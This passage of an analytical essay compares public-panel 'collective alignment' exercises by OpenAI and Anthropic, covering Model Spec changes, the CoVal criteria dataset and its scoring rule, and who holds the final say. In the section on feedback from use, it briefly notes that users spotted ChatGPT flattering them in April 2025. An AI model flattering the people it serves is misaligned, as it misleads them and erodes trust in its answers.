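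Many participants wanted to go further and allow political content tailored to particular audiences. A campaign could then ask for one version of the speech for young renters and another for retired homeowners. OpenAI did not adopt this, because of the risk that people would use its models to target individuals with political content on a large scale.

The participants' preference and OpenAI's decision can both be reasonable, because they answer different questions. A participant sees one request and one leaflet for young renters, which is ordinary politics. OpenAI has to consider what happens if anyone can produce millions of them. If a tailored message changes the vote of one reader in 1,000, a single message hardly matters, but ten million messages would change 10,000 votes. (These numbers are invented too.)

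A large share of participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already agreed in principle but deferred the change, saying that doing it responsibly needed more research and product work. So OpenAI made the change that fitted what it already meant, deferred one it favoured but wasn't ready for, and did not make the one it considered dangerous.

### What happened to the Model Spec afterwards

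OpenAI next updated the Spec on 12 September 2025. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credits the collective alignment process with "several other improvements" in that version but does not list them.

Comparing versions suggests what some of the changes were. The version OpenAI (2025) published on 11 April had a rule against encouraging self-harm, but it did not mention indirect hints. The version OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October extends the rule to people who only imply that they are in danger, for example by suggesting that everyone would be better off without them. It also adds an example in which a user asks for a paragraph against conversion therapy for gay and trans people, and the right response is to write it. This example fits the disagreement over criticism of pseudoscience.

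Neither change can be traced to the panel with confidence. OpenAI was also consulting mental health experts in 2025, who could have suggested the rule about indirect hints. The October version still barred erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts. According to a note beside that rule, users and developers who commented on the first Spec in 2024 were interested in a "grown-up mode", so the panel was repeating a request OpenAI had already heard.

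The announcements of later updates don't mention the panel. The October 2025 update covered mental health and emotional reliance, the December 2025 update covered teenagers, and the August 2026 update covered teenagers and how to handle false premises. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values, including honesty, care and faithfulness to what people intend, according to the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

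OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in collective alignment and similar ways of getting public feedback. It has continued its research, but in its release notes through October 2026 it credited the process with changes to the Spec only once.

### The reasons behind the rankings

OpenAI released the participants' rankings and explanations in August 2025. In January 2026 it added a dataset of the criteria that participants had rated and written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes this dataset, which covers 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria after cleaning. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this).

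The criteria show the main advantage of a panel over feedback from users. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants didn't want the chatbot to help him, even with advice that stayed within the law. They wanted it to warn him about the legal penalties and state a clear moral objection. The manager would probably give that answer a thumbs-down, and the women he turned away would never see the conversation. The panel could consider the women's interests because its members had no stake in the manager getting what he wanted.

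Other prompts show how much the criteria depend on who is on the panel. In one, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs are. For each prompt, Hitzig and colleagues selected up to four highly rated criteria that were supposed to be compatible. Two of the criteria for this prompt are that the answer should avoid expressing personal opinions and that it should affirm same-sex relationships as morally equal to heterosexual ones. An answer seems unlikely to fully satisfy both. Many religious parents would also reject the second, and a panel with more of them might not have produced it. Hitzig and colleagues warn that these short lists often reflect the dominant views among their participants.

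They also had to decide how much each criterion should count. In the full dataset, a criterion that an answer satisfies contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

to the answer's score, before the total is scaled. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 4, it contributes 4 × 2 = 8. A criterion that a participant wrote was rated only by that participant, because nobody else saw it. If its author gave it a 10, it contributes 10. One person who cares a lot can therefore outweigh sixteen who care a little. The researchers present this as only one possible rule and invite others to try their own.

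To test the scores, they asked 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new participants, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The test was hard because all the new answers were rewrites of one that participants had already liked. Still, the scores were less accurate for individuals than for the group, a reminder that "what the panel wanted" is partly a product of averaging.

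All the GPT-5 models the researchers tested scored well above 50%. An internal version that complied more often with harmful requests scored lowest. Participants' criteria therefore generally favoured caution, even though many participants had wanted looser rules on politics and erotica.

### Who should have the last word

Both companies controlled what their panels could decide, but at different points.

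| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the options | Researchers wrote the first 21 statements, participants the rest | OpenAI's models wrote the answers |
| How opinions became rules | A consensus score with a cut-off | Proposals by a researcher or a model |
| Who could reject a popular rule | Researchers, under moderation criteria set in advance | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
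| What the result affected | A research model | Some of the Model Spec |

Anthropic's participants had more control over the text, but OpenAI's were more likely to affect a product that hundreds of millions of people use. Companies may be willing to commit to following a vote only when the result would have little effect.

A sceptic could say that OpenAI picked the prompts it asked the public about, then kept the changes it liked. Picking the prompts may matter more than the veto over changes, because people are less likely to notice questions that were left out. The prompts concerned principles OpenAI considered subjective. OpenAI did not ask participants, for instance, whether ChatGPT should remember past conversations or be trained on users' ratings.

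OpenAI replies that people who rank answers one prompt at a time can't see risks that appear only at scale, and that its study wasn't designed to capture them. Its reviewers also considered whether a model could reliably work out a user's intentions, and what was practical. The risks at scale are a good reason to refuse tailored political content. Participants judged individual answers, and it would be rash to infer from this that the public wants mass political targeting.

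But the reply shows only that the rankings were insufficient, not that OpenAI should decide alone. OpenAI could have explained the danger to participants and asked them again, since people understand that one leaflet differs from ten million. If most still wanted tailored content, the case for refusing would be weaker. If they changed their minds, OpenAI could have refused with their support. OpenAI itself says that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance, and that better methods would give people more context and time.

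The veto is also hard to judge from outside because OpenAI has its own interests. The Model Spec lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A ban on tailored political messages protects voters, but it also protects OpenAI from scandal. Even if protecting voters is a sound reason for a ban, a company might cite it while refusing a popular change to protect itself. Publishing how many participants supported each rejected proposal, and what evidence outweighed their views, would help people judge which reason drove the decision. It might also limit the loss of trust that can follow when an organisation asks for opinions and then ignores them.

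OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy, so its veto is strongest where a shared public judgement would be most useful. The public's advice matters least for the lowest rules, which are defaults that users can change for themselves. No user can switch off the highest rules, which include those that protect other people. OpenAI has reason to be careful with these rules, because a mistake could be catastrophic and quick rankings by 1,000 people are weak evidence. That is a reason to consult people about them more thoroughly, with experts involved.

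### Cost, coverage and gaming compared with feedback from use

Panels of this size are cheap by the standards of AI companies. Lambert described an annotation contract of half a million dollars as small. The CoVal figures imply about 16,500 prompt reviews, or nearly 17 people per prompt. If a review took ten minutes and participants earned $20 an hour, their pay would come to about $55,000. (Neither the time nor the pay comes from OpenAI.) Staff time would add a good deal to that, especially if researchers read the explanations themselves.

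User ratings cost almost nothing to collect once the buttons exist, and there are far more of them than panel ratings. With 17 people per prompt, a split of 10 to 7 could easily be due to chance. A panel like OpenAI's can therefore show patterns across many prompts, but it can't reliably show what the public prefers on any single one.

A panel can reach people whom ratings miss, but neither trial did so fully. Anthropic turned away people who knew nothing about generative AI, and OpenAI required everyone to read English. A panel also covers only what its organisers think to ask about. In April 2025, users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, without being asked to look for it. A panel voting on general rules would almost certainly have opposed flattery, but would not have known that the new model was flattering people.

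A panel would be harder for outsiders to manipulate. Trolls could join BlenderBot's public demo and mislabel as many messages as they liked, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI recruited their participants and limited how much each could contribute. Anthropic's participants could vote on any number of statements, but only once on each. Flattery is also less likely to earn a model good ratings from a panel, because an answer that flatters the person who wrote the prompt doesn't flatter the panel member reading it, and may annoy them.

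Participants could still exaggerate their views. On Anthropic's panel, a group could have blocked its rivals' statements by disagreeing with all of them, because a low score in one group is enough to exclude a statement. Under the CoVal formula, participants would benefit from giving their own criterion a 10. Neither company reported signs of this, and participants had little reason to try, since they may have doubted that their answers would change anything. They would have more reason to exaggerate if companies promised to follow the results.

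The organisers can influence the outcome far more than any participant can. They can choose convenient prompts, or a cut-off that excludes an awkward rule, and the panel would look just as representative. The data from both trials is public, so outsiders can recalculate the results with a different cut-off. But someone independent of the company would have to run another panel to find out what people would have said about other prompts.
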